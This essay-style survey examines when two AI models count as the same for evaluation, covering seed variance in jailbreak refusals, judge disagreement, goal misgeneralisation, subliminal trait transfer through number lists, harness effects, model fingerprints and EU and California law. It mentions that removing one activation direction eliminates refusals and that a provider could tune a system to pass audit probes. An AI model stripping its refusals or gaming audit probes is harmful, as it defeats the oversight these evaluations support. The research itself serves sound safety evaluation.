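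D'Amour and colleagues call a procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They found signs of this in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and health records. They distinguish underspecification from the problem of misleading training data. For example, doctors often mark suspicious skin lesions with ink, so a network that learns to detect cancer from photographs of marked lesions will tend to rely on the ink. Any network trained on those photographs should have the same fault. When a procedure is underspecified, several solutions fit the data equally well, and different runs can have different faults.

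#### Language models with one training recipe

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much of a language model's behaviour depends on each stage of training. Pretraining is the first pass over large amounts of text, and post-training is everything after it. They pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets, then gave each model the same safety training twice, with different random seeds, producing 150 models with a billion weights each. They sampled 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to do something it should refuse, and recorded how often each model failed to refuse each prompt.

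After correction for sampling noise, the refusal patterns of two models from the same pretraining run had an average correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for two models from different pretraining runs on the same data, and only slightly lower, at 0.779, for two models trained on different data. Some agreement is unsurprising, because certain prompts are hard for any model to refuse.

Differences between datasets mattered more for the average failure rate. They accounted for about 49% of its variance, compared with 32% for pretraining runs and 19% for post-training seeds. So two runs of one procedure may have similar failure rates and still fail on different prompts.

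The software that labelled refusals missed many of them, but the gap between same-run and different-run models remained when the researchers labelled 1,200 responses by hand. The gap also appeared in models with 150 million and 300 million weights, but nobody has yet shown that it appears in much larger ones.

In this study the post-training seed made little difference, but in the BERT experiment the last stage alone produced large differences. Chang and colleagues changed only the order of the post-training examples, whereas McCoy and colleagues also started the last layer from new random weights. Their models differed most on a kind of sentence that the training data contained little information about. An evaluator therefore can't assume that one stage matters and another doesn't.

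#### Fixing the seed

Chang and colleagues also repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed. The starting weights were bit-for-bit identical, and the data came in the same order. After post-training, models from different runs with this seed had an average correlation of 0.844. This is much closer to the 0.814 for models trained with different seeds on the same data than to the 0.985 for models that share a pretraining run.

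A training procedure specified by its code, data and seed may still define a distribution over policies rather than a single policy. The likely cause is that processors add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. A tiny difference early in training can grow over billions of operations. A procedure that also fixed the order of every addition would produce a single policy, but few descriptions of training are that detailed.

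#### What varies and what stays put

Some traits vary much more than others between runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports on three training runs that differed only in seed. All three models reasoned entirely in Greek, as intended, and at about the same length. But the share of answers that lacked the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%.

An overall score can hide such differences. *CaveBench* (2026) tested models on questions whose answers are sequences of one to six events. Two runs of the same preference-training method both scored 57.2% overall, but one was two points better on four-event sequences and the other was slightly better on longer ones. With another method, two runs got the same score on six-event sequences but differed by 13 correct answers out of 200 on four-event sequences.

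Other studies found much more stability. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) added 45 pretraining runs across five sizes of a small language model and found highly consistent training dynamics, with a few outlier runs. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), two reinforcement learning runs differed by at most 2.1 points on every benchmark except one, where they differed by 4.0. These results are compatible with the less stable ones, because benchmark scores average over many inputs and can hide differences on individual ones. McCoy and colleagues also found consistent averages on familiar inputs.

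### Telling real differences from noise

Two runs of the same training procedure can score differently on a test set but perform about equally well on the distribution it was drawn from. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports training two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on one task. For the smaller model, the standard deviation of the error rate between runs was 0.80 percentage points on the test set but an estimated 0.21 points on the whole distribution. Most of the variation came from chance differences in which test questions each run got right. For the larger model, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all the variation reflected differences in how well the runs performed on the whole distribution.

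*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) compares robot-arm policies trained on the same demonstrations with different seeds. Even a single trained policy scored differently when tested twice. For some types of policy, the differences between seeds were no larger than chance would explain. For SmolVLA they were larger, and the policies differed in whether the arm started moving at all.

To compare two procedures, an evaluator needs enough runs of each to see past the variation between seeds. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the true difference between the procedures' averages, the number of runs of each procedure is about

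$$n \approx 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. *What Broke & Why* (2026) measured a σ of about 5 percentage points in reinforcement learning on language models. At that level, detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes 99.

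The evaluator has to estimate σ first, and a few runs give a poor estimate. In the Greek experiment, three runs gave a standard deviation of 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. *CRAX* (2026), a reinforcement learning benchmark, describes tasks on which three runs agreed closely, but 17 more runs showed that the agreement was due to chance.

Henderson and colleagues found in 2018 that runs of a single algorithm could have learning curves that didn't overlap, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Agarwal and colleagues later took statistical uncertainty into account and found that several well-known improvements on Atari games vanished or reversed.

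*Why2Speak* (2026) provides an example with two reward objectives for a language model, one rewarding accuracy and the other rewarding faithful reasoning. The table shows a measure of how much the model's behaviour depended on its reasoning.

| Objective | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.046 | −0.070 | 0.110 | 0.029 |
| Faithfulness | 0.080 | 0.110 | 0.063 | 0.084 |

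A researcher who ran each objective once could have found faithfulness ahead by 0.180 or behind by 0.047, depending on the seeds. According to the paper, a conclusion from one run may therefore reflect training noise rather than a property of the reward function.

### Reward models from the same comparisons

Reward models vary between runs too. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same human comparisons and had them score the same answers. On each of four kinds of prompt, the variance of the ten scores for an answer averaged more than 4, so a typical score was about 2 points from the average of the ten. If one answer scores 2 points higher than another, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people will prefer it 88% of the time.

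According to the paper, an arbitrary constant for each prompt can't fully explain this variation. The ten models shared an underlying network and differed only in a separately trained final part, so training them entirely separately could well produce more variation. But variance in scores doesn't measure how often the models rank answers differently.

The training data can't resolve every such disagreement. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that comparisons leave a reward model underdetermined outside the answers they cover. For example, two runs can fit all the comparisons about short answers but generalize differently to long ones. Adding comparisons that include long answers would help here, unlike in the case of an added constant.

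### One rubric and several judges

A reward rule in code usually gives the same scores wherever it runs, apart from rounding. A rule in ordinary language needs someone to apply it, and developers now often use a language model, called a judge. Two judges may give different scores under the same rule, so the reward function in use is the rule and the judge together.

*VIAS* (2026) had two judges decide whether responses complied with particular values. They gave the same label to 87.6% of 41,376 items. This sounds high, but when one label is much more common than the others, two judges will often agree by chance. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

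$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. Here κ was 0.544, which implies a chance rate of about 73%. The judges therefore achieved only a little over half of the possible improvement on chance. For one model, the first judge found compliance in 63.9% of cases and the second in 46.6%, although they were reading the same responses.

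Judges can agree on rankings even when they disagree on scores. In *Beyond Recall* (2026), Google's Gemini models scored answers about one point higher than the other judges on a 1-to-5 scale, but ranked the answers in much the same order. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), two judges agreed imperfectly on individual responses (κ = 0.80) but ranked eight models in the same order.

High overall agreement between judges can also hide frequent disagreement about particular models. Two judges in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) agreed on whether to give a failing score in 99.1% of 72,587 cases. When the paper grouped these scores into sets, the judges disagreed at least once in fewer than 10% of the sets for most models, but in about 30% for Llama 3.3 and 29% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was itself one of the judges. *SpecEval* (2025) found that two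 of its judges slightly favoured their own outputs when applying their own company's specification. A second judge from another company is therefore a useful check, but it can't show which judge applied the rubric correctly.

#### When the rule is at fault

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested five OpenAI models against the specification OpenAI publishes for its models' behaviour. They wrote requests that set two reasonable values against each other, such as a request for a punchy business case that leaves out all the risks. The five models responded very differently to more than 26,000 of these requests, although all five were supposed to follow the same specification.

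Three judge models, each given the full specification, then decided whether responses complied with it. Any two judges agreed about 70% of the time. In a sample of 1,000 requests that divided the OpenAI models, the judges passed all five models by majority vote in 17.9% of cases. In those cases, the specification apparently allowed quite different responses.

Every model failed on 0.7% of the requests where the models differed least and 9.7% of those where they differed most. The second figure rose to 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough for a failure. When Zhang and colleagues read such cases, they found contradictory principles and wording open to different reasonable interpretations.

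A rule can show that a response is wrong only where the rule gives a clear answer. If two principles conflict, every response breaks one of them, and counting violations measures a fault in the document rather than in the models. Before calling a deviation an error, an evaluator should check that at least one possible response would have complied.

### One reward function, another goal

Even an unambiguous reward rule doesn't determine what a policy trained on it will pursue. Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) using CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

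In training, a reward for reaching the end would have given the agent almost exactly the same rewards as the one for reaching the coin, and moving right was apparently easier to learn. The agent is wrong to run past the coin under the written rule, but if the evaluator looks only at behaviour, it is a competent policy for a different reward function.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. It occurs when an agent gets a low reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward. They exclude agents that stop acting sensibly. Under their formal definition, the agent's path through the new environment must be more probable if the agent is optimising some reward function than if it is following an arbitrary policy.

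Other agents showed versions of the same problem. One agent was trained to reach a yellow line in a maze. When it later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Another agent earned rewards for opening chests, which requires keys. Keys were scarce in training, and when there were plenty, the agent still tried to collect them all before opening the remaining chests, although that only delayed its rewards.

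These results were consistent across several random seeds, which limits what an evaluator can learn by repeating a training run. If runs disagree on a new input, the procedure didn't determine the answer. If they agree, they may all have learned the intended goal, or the same wrong one because it was easier to learn. An evaluator can distinguish these cases only with a test in which the two goals lead to different behavior, such as moving the coin.

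Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour when the coin moved. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level could find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, changed the training method instead of the levels. A standard agent beat the paper's baseline by only 3.63% at getting randomly placed coins, and even that gain might have come from avoiding hazards. An agent trained with the new method beat the baseline by 16.20% and got the coin 71.70% of the time. The reward function was the same throughout, so policies trained with the same reward rule can have different goals if other parts of the training procedure differ.

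### When the training text hides its origin

Part of a procedure can be invisible in its data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one language model passes a trait to another through text that has nothing to do with the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models. It has four steps:

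1. Tell a model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. Discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Train a copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining answers, without telling it about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

Nief and colleagues trained each student on 10,000 lists of numbers using LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small addition to them. The rank of this addition limits how complex it can be. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, mentioned each animal before training, after training at the rank Cloud and colleagues used, and after training at the rank with the strongest effect.

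| Animal | Before training | Rank 8 | Strongest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5% | 39.0% | 39.0% (rank 8) |
| Wolf | 8.9% | 20.8% | 50.4% (rank 32) |
| Eagle | 4.7% | 22.8% | 71.9% (rank 128) |
| Owl | 1.3% | 10.9% | 21.4% (rank 64) |

The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, and they saw almost none of it in Llama 3.1. It also depended on the hidden instructions before each prompt. The student trained on the cat-lover's numbers mentioned cats 39.0% of the time when those instructions named Qwen, as they had in training, and 1.0% of the time when they named ChatGPT. Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is an artifact of LoRA. Their evidence supports this well for the open models they tested. But Cloud and colleagues found stronger and more consistent effects in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning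 service works.

Cloud and colleagues also reported that the effect did not appear when teacher and student had different base models. A plausible explanation is that a model's preference for cats is accidentally linked to its choice of numbers, and that these links depend on the model's starting weights. Learning to imitate the teacher's numbers would then strengthen the preference only in a student that started from the same weights as the teacher.

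Two sets of number lists could therefore look equally harmless to a reader but affect a student differently, depending on which model wrote them. To establish that two training procedures are the same, an evaluator may need to know where the data came from and which weights the training started from, as well as the data's topic and format.

### What two outputs can have in common

People also ask whether two outputs came from "the same AI". This can mean at least four things:

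- *Same weights.* The same set of numbers produced both outputs.
- *Same pretraining.* The weights may differ, but both models descend from one pretraining run.
- *Same reward.* Training scored both outputs together, so that each had an incentive to help the other succeed.
- *Same role in training.* Both outputs answer the kind of prompt that training rewarded in the same way, such as requests to write code.

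These can come apart in any training setup that uses several prompts or several models:

| Two outputs | Weights | Pretraining | Reward | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model plays both sides of a chess game | same | same | opposed | same |
| One model writes code and, in separate training, marks essays | same | same | different | different |
| A coding model and a poetry model, fine-tuned from one base | different | same | different | different |
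| Two companies' models write alternate lines of a program, and training scores the result | different | different | same | same |

Roles affect behaviour only if the model can tell them apart. If a developer rewards brevity on some prompts and detail on others, but nothing in the prompts distinguishes the two groups, the model can't learn to be brief on one and detailed on the other.

Each meaning is useful for different predictions. In the experiments of Chang and colleagues, the pretraining run best predicted which prompts a model would fail to refuse. Reward and role better predict what training encouraged the model to do in a given situation. For instance, the two sides in the chess game share every weight, but training that rewards a player for winning doesn't encourage it to help its opponent.

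### One trained system or many runs

An evaluator should test the exact model that a company is about to release. Other runs of the same training procedure can suggest what to look for, but they can't replace that test. Among the models Chang and colleagues trained, the attack that worked best on one model was also the best on another in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, compared with 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs on the same data.

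A claim about a procedure needs evidence from several training runs. "This dataset makes models safer" and "this reward produces more faithful reasoning" are both claims about procedures, even if the evidence comes from a single model. Chang and colleagues ranked pairs of datasets by testing one model from each. In 23.4% of comparisons, the order was the reverse of the one they got from all the models. Averaging over three pretraining runs cut the standard error for a dataset from 3.44 percentage points to 1.99.

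The runs have to repeat the stage of training that the claim is about. Someone who says that a safety-training method works on any model pretrained on certain data has to vary the pretraining run, because ten post-training seeds on one base model wouldn't show how much the result depends on that base. Repeating pretraining can take a lot of computation. Chang and colleagues cite a set of models with seven billion weights, each of which took about 15,000 hours of processor time.

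Pairing can reduce the number of runs needed. Sellam and colleagues recommend it for testing a change to a procedure, such as an extra stage of training. The evaluator applies the change to a copy of each of several pretrained models and compares each copy with its original. If the scores of originals and copies have a correlation of ρ across the models, the number needed is multiplied by 1 − ρ. With a correlation of 0.9, detecting a 2-point gain when σ is 5 points takes about 10 pairs instead of 99.

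An average over runs is the wrong measure if the concern is an occasional bad run. If each run has a one-in-five chance of producing a model with a dangerous fault, three runs will all be free of it 51% of the time. By the same calculation as for agreeing tests, three clean runs rule out only fault rates above 63% at 95% confidence, and it takes 59 clean runs to lower that bound to 5%. Few developers can afford that many, so testing each new model for the fault before using it is usually more practical.

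## When does an evaluation of one system hold for another?

Even when an evaluator tests the exact model that a company is about to release, the test covers only one prompt, one set of tools and one safety filter. Customers may run the same weights with different software, and the company may update any part of the system the following week. Whether the result still holds depends on which of these parts affected it.

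### The weights and the software around them

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It determines what the model sees, which actions it can take, and what it can carry over from one step to the next. The harness can change a model's score greatly, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by ARC Prize, is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on the same day.

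The lower score came from the Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The higher one came from the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The two runs also differed in reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts. The full results separate the two effects:

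| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At equal reasoning effort, switching from the Standard harness to the other adds between 36 and 81 points. The measured benefit of reasoning also depends on the harness. Going from no reasoning to the maximum adds 27.5 points in the Standard harness and 1.9 in the other, where there is little left to gain.

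Both figures depend on the harness as well as the weights. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to find out what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

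No fixed rate converts one kind of score into the other. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and condensing conversations tripled Sol's score. Astra's score at maximum effort rose by a factor of only 1.6, and tripling it would have put it above 100%.

Successes carry over better than failures. If a model completes a task in one harness, its weights are capable of the task with that much help, and anyone who obtains the weights may be able to build a similar harness. A failure may only mean that the harness was poor. An evaluator who had tried Astra only at low effort in the Standard harness would have seen a score of 17.5% and could easily have concluded that most of these games were too hard for it.

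Safety results depend on the surrounding software too. Suppose a chatbot service stops 99% of dangerous requests. The model refuses 90%, and a separate filter catches 90% of the rest. If the company publishes the weights, people can run the model without the filter, and the share of dangerous requests that succeed rises from 1% to 10%. A test of the whole service would not show how much of the 99% came from the model.

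An evaluation of a reward model also depends on the policy being trained. Razin and colleagues found that a reward model that trains one policy quickly can train another poorly. Replacing the policy can therefore make the evaluation out of date, even if the reward model hasn't changed.

### When the name stays and the system changes

In April 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI traced this to a training update, which it rolled back within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested GPT-4o days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied.

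Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, give a general account of this problem. They define a configuration as everything that may materially affect the behaviour under test, including the weights, hidden instructions, tools, filters, settings, serving software and hardware. A resolution r takes an identifier i, such as a model's public name, and returns the configuration that people reach by using it. The resolution is stable for i over a context C if there is one configuration s such that

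$$r(i; c) = s \quad \text{for every observation } c \text{ in } C.$$

A name has referential stability in a context if it refers to the same configuration throughout that context. The context can be a period of time, a region, a group of users or a combination of these.

A claim about a system is bound if the name in it refers to some configuration and is stable over the whole context in which people will use the claim. Otherwise it is unbound, though it may still be true of the system that somebody tested. For example, "this model refuses 95% of harmful requests" combines two claims: that some configuration refused 95%, and that the name still refers to that configuration. If a second team repeats the test and gets 80%, the first team may have made a mistake, the methods may differ, or the system may have changed. Without a stable name, the second team can't tell which.

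Programmers face the same problem when they refer to versions of their code. In Git, a system for tracking changes, a branch name moves to newer versions by design. A tag marks one version by convention, but someone can move it. A commit hash is computed from the content, so it always refers to the same version. The public name of an online model often works like a branch name, but evaluators treat it like a hash, as if the version behind it never changed.

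#### A test of OpenAI's fingerprints

One of OpenAI's interfaces returns a code called `system_fingerprint` with each answer. According to OpenAI's documentation, the code identifies the backend configuration that served the request. Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether it could serve as a stable reference. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they collected 69,600 codes, 11,600 for each of six model names. They always sent the same prompt with the same settings from one account, so any variation had to come from OpenAI's side.

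| Model name | Different codes | Share of the most common code |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 77 | 14.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4.1 | 223 | 7.2% |

The names with dates are supposed to refer to fixed versions, but none of them returned a stable code. The chance that two random requests for the same name return matching codes is at most the share of the most common code, so even for the name with the most consistent codes, two requests would match less than a fifth of the time.

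These results show that the code can't be used to check that a system is the one somebody evaluated. They are much weaker evidence that the models' behaviour changed, because Ristea and Mavroudis recorded only codes, not behaviour. OpenAI does not publish exactly what the code depends on, and the code may change when a request goes to a different type of server. A new code, like a new hash of a weight file, shows that something is different but not whether the difference matters.

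The codes carry some information. The undated name gpt-4o shared 121 codes with gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which fits OpenAI's statement that gpt-4o points to that version. But OpenAI has deprecated the field that holds these codes and left it out of its newer interface.

### Two ways to keep a claim attached

The first remedy that Ristea and Mavroudis propose is cryptographic attestation. The provider runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor, and commits to the weights and settings at startup. The hardware produces a report tied to that configuration, and the system signs each answer with a key linked to the report. An auditor who recorded the report during an evaluation can later check whether an answer came from the same configuration, without seeing the weights. Some researchers are developing a variant that uses zero-knowledge proofs, which would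 let a provider prove that a model with a given hash produced an answer without revealing the model.

Attestation needs the provider's cooperation, suitable hardware and a key-management system that AI services do not yet have. It also gives no protection against a provider that controls the whole attestation system. Harmless and dangerous changes both alter the report, so somebody still has to decide whether the old results hold. And if the model can search the web, its answers may change because the web has changed, even when every attested component is the same.

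The other remedy doesn't need the provider's cooperation. An auditor sends a set of test prompts, called probes, stores a summary of the answers, and later checks whether new answers fit it. Statistical tests such as Model Equality Testing can make the comparison. The result is only probable, and the method has to tolerate ordinary variation between servers without reporting a new model.

A provider that recognises the probes could also adjust a new system to answer them as the old one did. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest publishing some probes, so others can repeat the check, and keeping the rest secret and changing them regularly. If only the answers to the secret probes change, the provider may have adapted to the test. They recommend attestation for audits, where a provider may want to hide a change, and probing for research, where the main risk is an unannounced change.

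### What carries over to a new checkpoint

In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which are copies of the model's weights saved at different points in training. One task, The Last Ones, was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April, reports that the earlier checkpoint completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that the newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10.

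The success rate doubled, but ten attempts are too few to establish a difference. Fisher's exact test shows why. There were 9 successes in 20 attempts overall. If the checkpoints were equally good, any 9 of the 20 attempts would be equally likely to be the successes, and there are 167,960 ways to choose them. In 62,120 of these, the successes divide between the checkpoints at least as unevenly as 3 and 6, so

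$$p = \frac{62{,}120}{167{,}960} \approx 0.37.$$

Two equally good checkpoints would therefore produce a gap this large more than a third of the time. The 95% intervals are also wide, at about 7% to 65% for the first checkpoint and 26% to 88% for the second. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, an evaluator would need roughly 40 to 50 attempts with each checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

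The result doesn't show that the checkpoints are equally good either. AISI had other evidence of improvement: the newer checkpoint completed a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier one never had. But the earlier checkpoint may also be able to complete it. If it also had ten attempts, Fisher's test gives p = 0.21 for this comparison.

AISI concludes that later iterations of one model can meaningfully change estimates of what frontier models can do. That is a good reason to test each new checkpoint, even though the counts of 3 and 6 successes can't support the conclusion by themselves. Evaluators could also learn more from the same number of attempts by comparing how many of the 32 steps each attempt completed. The earlier checkpoint averaged 22 steps, so many of its failures were probably partial successes.

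### Quantizing, fine-tuning and distilling

Quantizing a model rounds its weights. Gao and colleagues' test could usually detect this change, but the model's average score may stay the same even when its individual answers differ.

Suppose a model refuses 950 of 1,000 harmful prompts and its quantized version refuses 945. The quantized version might answer 40 prompts that the original refused, and refuse 35 that the original answered. A split of 40 to 35 is well within chance, so it is no evidence that quantizing made the model less safe on average. But the 40 matter to someone looking for a harmful prompt that the model will answer. To find them, the evaluator has to run both versions on the same prompts and compare the results prompt by prompt, with repeated samples if the answers vary.

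Quantizing a reward model mostly affects close decisions. If rounding changes each score by at most 0.05, it can reverse the order of two answers only when their original scores are within 0.1 of each other. The top answers in best-of-N selection may often be that close, so the quantized model could pick a different answer, but the original model would have scored that answer at most 0.1 below its own choice. An evaluator who knows the size of the rounding error can therefore carry over much of the original result without new human comparisons.

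The effects of fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, are harder to bound. They can spread well beyond the topic of the new data, as happened when Gao and colleagues trained models on code and when Nief and colleagues trained them on lists of numbers. Repeating only the tests that resemble the fine-tuning data would miss such changes.

Refusals are particularly fragile once other people can alter the weights. In the language models from *Same behavior, different mechanism*, removing one direction from the internal activity eliminated nearly all refusals. A high refusal rate for a model with published weights is therefore weak evidence that modified versions will refuse. Evidence of a dangerous capability remains relevant after others modify the model, because anyone who wants the capability can keep using the original.

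In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. The student may be smaller and have a different architecture, so findings about the teacher's internal parts may not apply to it. Findings about the teacher's behaviour hold for the student at best on inputs like those in the imitation data. If that data contains no harmful requests, it contains no examples of the teacher refusing them, so the teacher's refusal rate doesn't predict the student's. Unwanted traits may still transfer, even through unrelated text, as in subliminal learning. An evaluator should therefore test the student for the teacher's known faults, without skipping tests on which the teacher did well.

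### Ten small updates

Companies often can't repeat every test when they update a model, so a natural policy is to accept an update if its score stays within some tolerance of the previous version's. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests, the tolerance is 2 percentage points, and each of ten updates lowers the refusal rate by 1 point. Every update passes, but the final version refuses 85% of harmful requests, 10 points below the original, and harmful requests succeed three times as often.

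Like agreement on 99% of inputs, "within 2 points of" is not an equivalence relation, so an approval can't be extended from version to version indefinitely. The changes add up to 10 points only if they all go the same way. If each update were equally likely to raise or lower the rate by 1 point, the tenth version would typically be about 3 points from the first. But updates often have a common aim, such as fewer complaints about unnecessary refusals, which would push the rate in one direction.

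The simplest solution is to compare each version with the last fully evaluated one rather than with its immediate predecessor. In the example, the third update would then fail because it is 3 points below the start. If only neighbouring versions can be compared, the evaluator can add up the sizes of the changes and repeat the full evaluation before the total exceeds 2 points.

Sorting scores into bands, such as 90% to 95% and 95% to 100%, gives an equivalence relation, but the boundaries between bands are arbitrary. Models scoring 94.9% and 95.1% count as different, while models scoring 95.1% and 99.9% count as the same.

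Sampling error makes a tolerance even less reliable. If a model's true refusal rate falls from 95% to 92% between versions, and each version is tested on 500 separate prompts, the measured rates will be within 2 points of each other about a quarter of the time. An 80% chance of detecting a one-point fall from 95% requires around 8,200 prompts for each version.

### What the law treats as a new model

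Legislators face the same question, because a company needs to know when an update calls for a new assessment. The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and a new one after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A system that keeps learning can therefore change a good deal without a new assessment if the provider documented those changes in advance.

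How this will work in practice is still unsettled. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the European policy research centre CERRE, the EU's AI Office is preparing guidelines on substantial modification, and the high-risk rules will apply from late 2027 or 2028.

General-purpose models, including large language models, have separate rules. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply a different test depending on who changes the model. If the original provider changes it, it remains the same model from the start of its large pretraining run through all later development. This is identity by generating rule, where the pretraining run is the part that counts. On this reading, the two Mythos Preview checkpoints are one model if they came from the same pretraining run.

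A provider is not entitled to reuse old test results just because a new checkpoint counts as the same model. For the most advanced models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk, the provider must keep assessing the risks throughout the model's life. The broad definition of "model" determines what those duties cover, but a new checkpoint may still need new tests.

If another company makes the change, it becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. That standard concerns what the model can do and the harm it could cause, but the Commission's indicator is the amount of computation used in training. The company normally becomes a provider if its modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the threshold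 is 10²⁵. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. The new provider has to document only the modification, but if the original model had systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too.

Computation is easy to measure but a poor guide to changes in behaviour. Removing the direction that carries refusals takes almost no training, so it would fall far below the threshold. A regulator could still call that change significant, because the threshold is only indicative and the guidelines are not binding. Ten companies could also modify a model in turn, each using a tenth of the original computation, and none would cross the threshold alone. For now, the Commission expects few modifications to reach it.

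The same fine-tuning can therefore legally create a new model when a customer does it but not when the original provider does. If a customer fine-tunes through the provider's online service, the guidelines suggest that who made the change may depend on who controls the weights.

The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives companies a way to show that they comply for models with systemic risk. It requires a full risk assessment before a company puts such a model on the market, and again later under certain conditions. In between, the company runs lighter tests at trigger points that it defines in advance, for example by time, training computation or the number of people with access. The company need not repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. The obligations apply to the model, but the assessment should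 also consider the software around it, as far as the company can foresee that software.

The code also allows results to carry over between models. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company can skip independent external evaluation if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies, and comparable benchmark performance is part of the test. This criterion is mainly behavioural, and the small differences it allows could add up. If each exempt model could serve as the comparison for the next, the last might be very different from any model that outsiders had evaluated. Comparing every model with one that external evaluators tested would prevent this.

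According to Ristea and Mavroudis, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires developers to disclose a "substantial modification". The Act sets no threshold for "substantial", either in computation or in changes to test scores. Instead, large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide. Two developers could therefore make the same change to similar models, and only one might have to publish a new report.

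## Is there one correct criterion of sameness?

Legislators can define "the same model" in whatever way suits the law. Some researchers think every criterion of sameness is a choice of this kind. Others think that at least some questions of sameness, such as whether two systems use the same algorithm, have factual answers that people can get wrong.

### Glukhov's case for convention

In *Position*, a 2026 ICML paper, Vacslav Glukhov argues that a trained model has no identity of its own. Developers name a model, number its versions and describe retraining as an update, as if one object lasted through the changes. The EU's AI Act also requires companies to identify and trace their AI systems. Glukhov considers whether behaviour, structure or training process could make two models the same, and concludes that none of them is enough.

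He objects to behaviour as the criterion on the familiar ground that two models can agree on any set of tests and still differ on other inputs. He contrasts trained models, which get their behaviour from data, with ordinary software, which has a specification and which people can in principle test completely. He concludes that whether two models have the same function is undetermined, not just hard to check.

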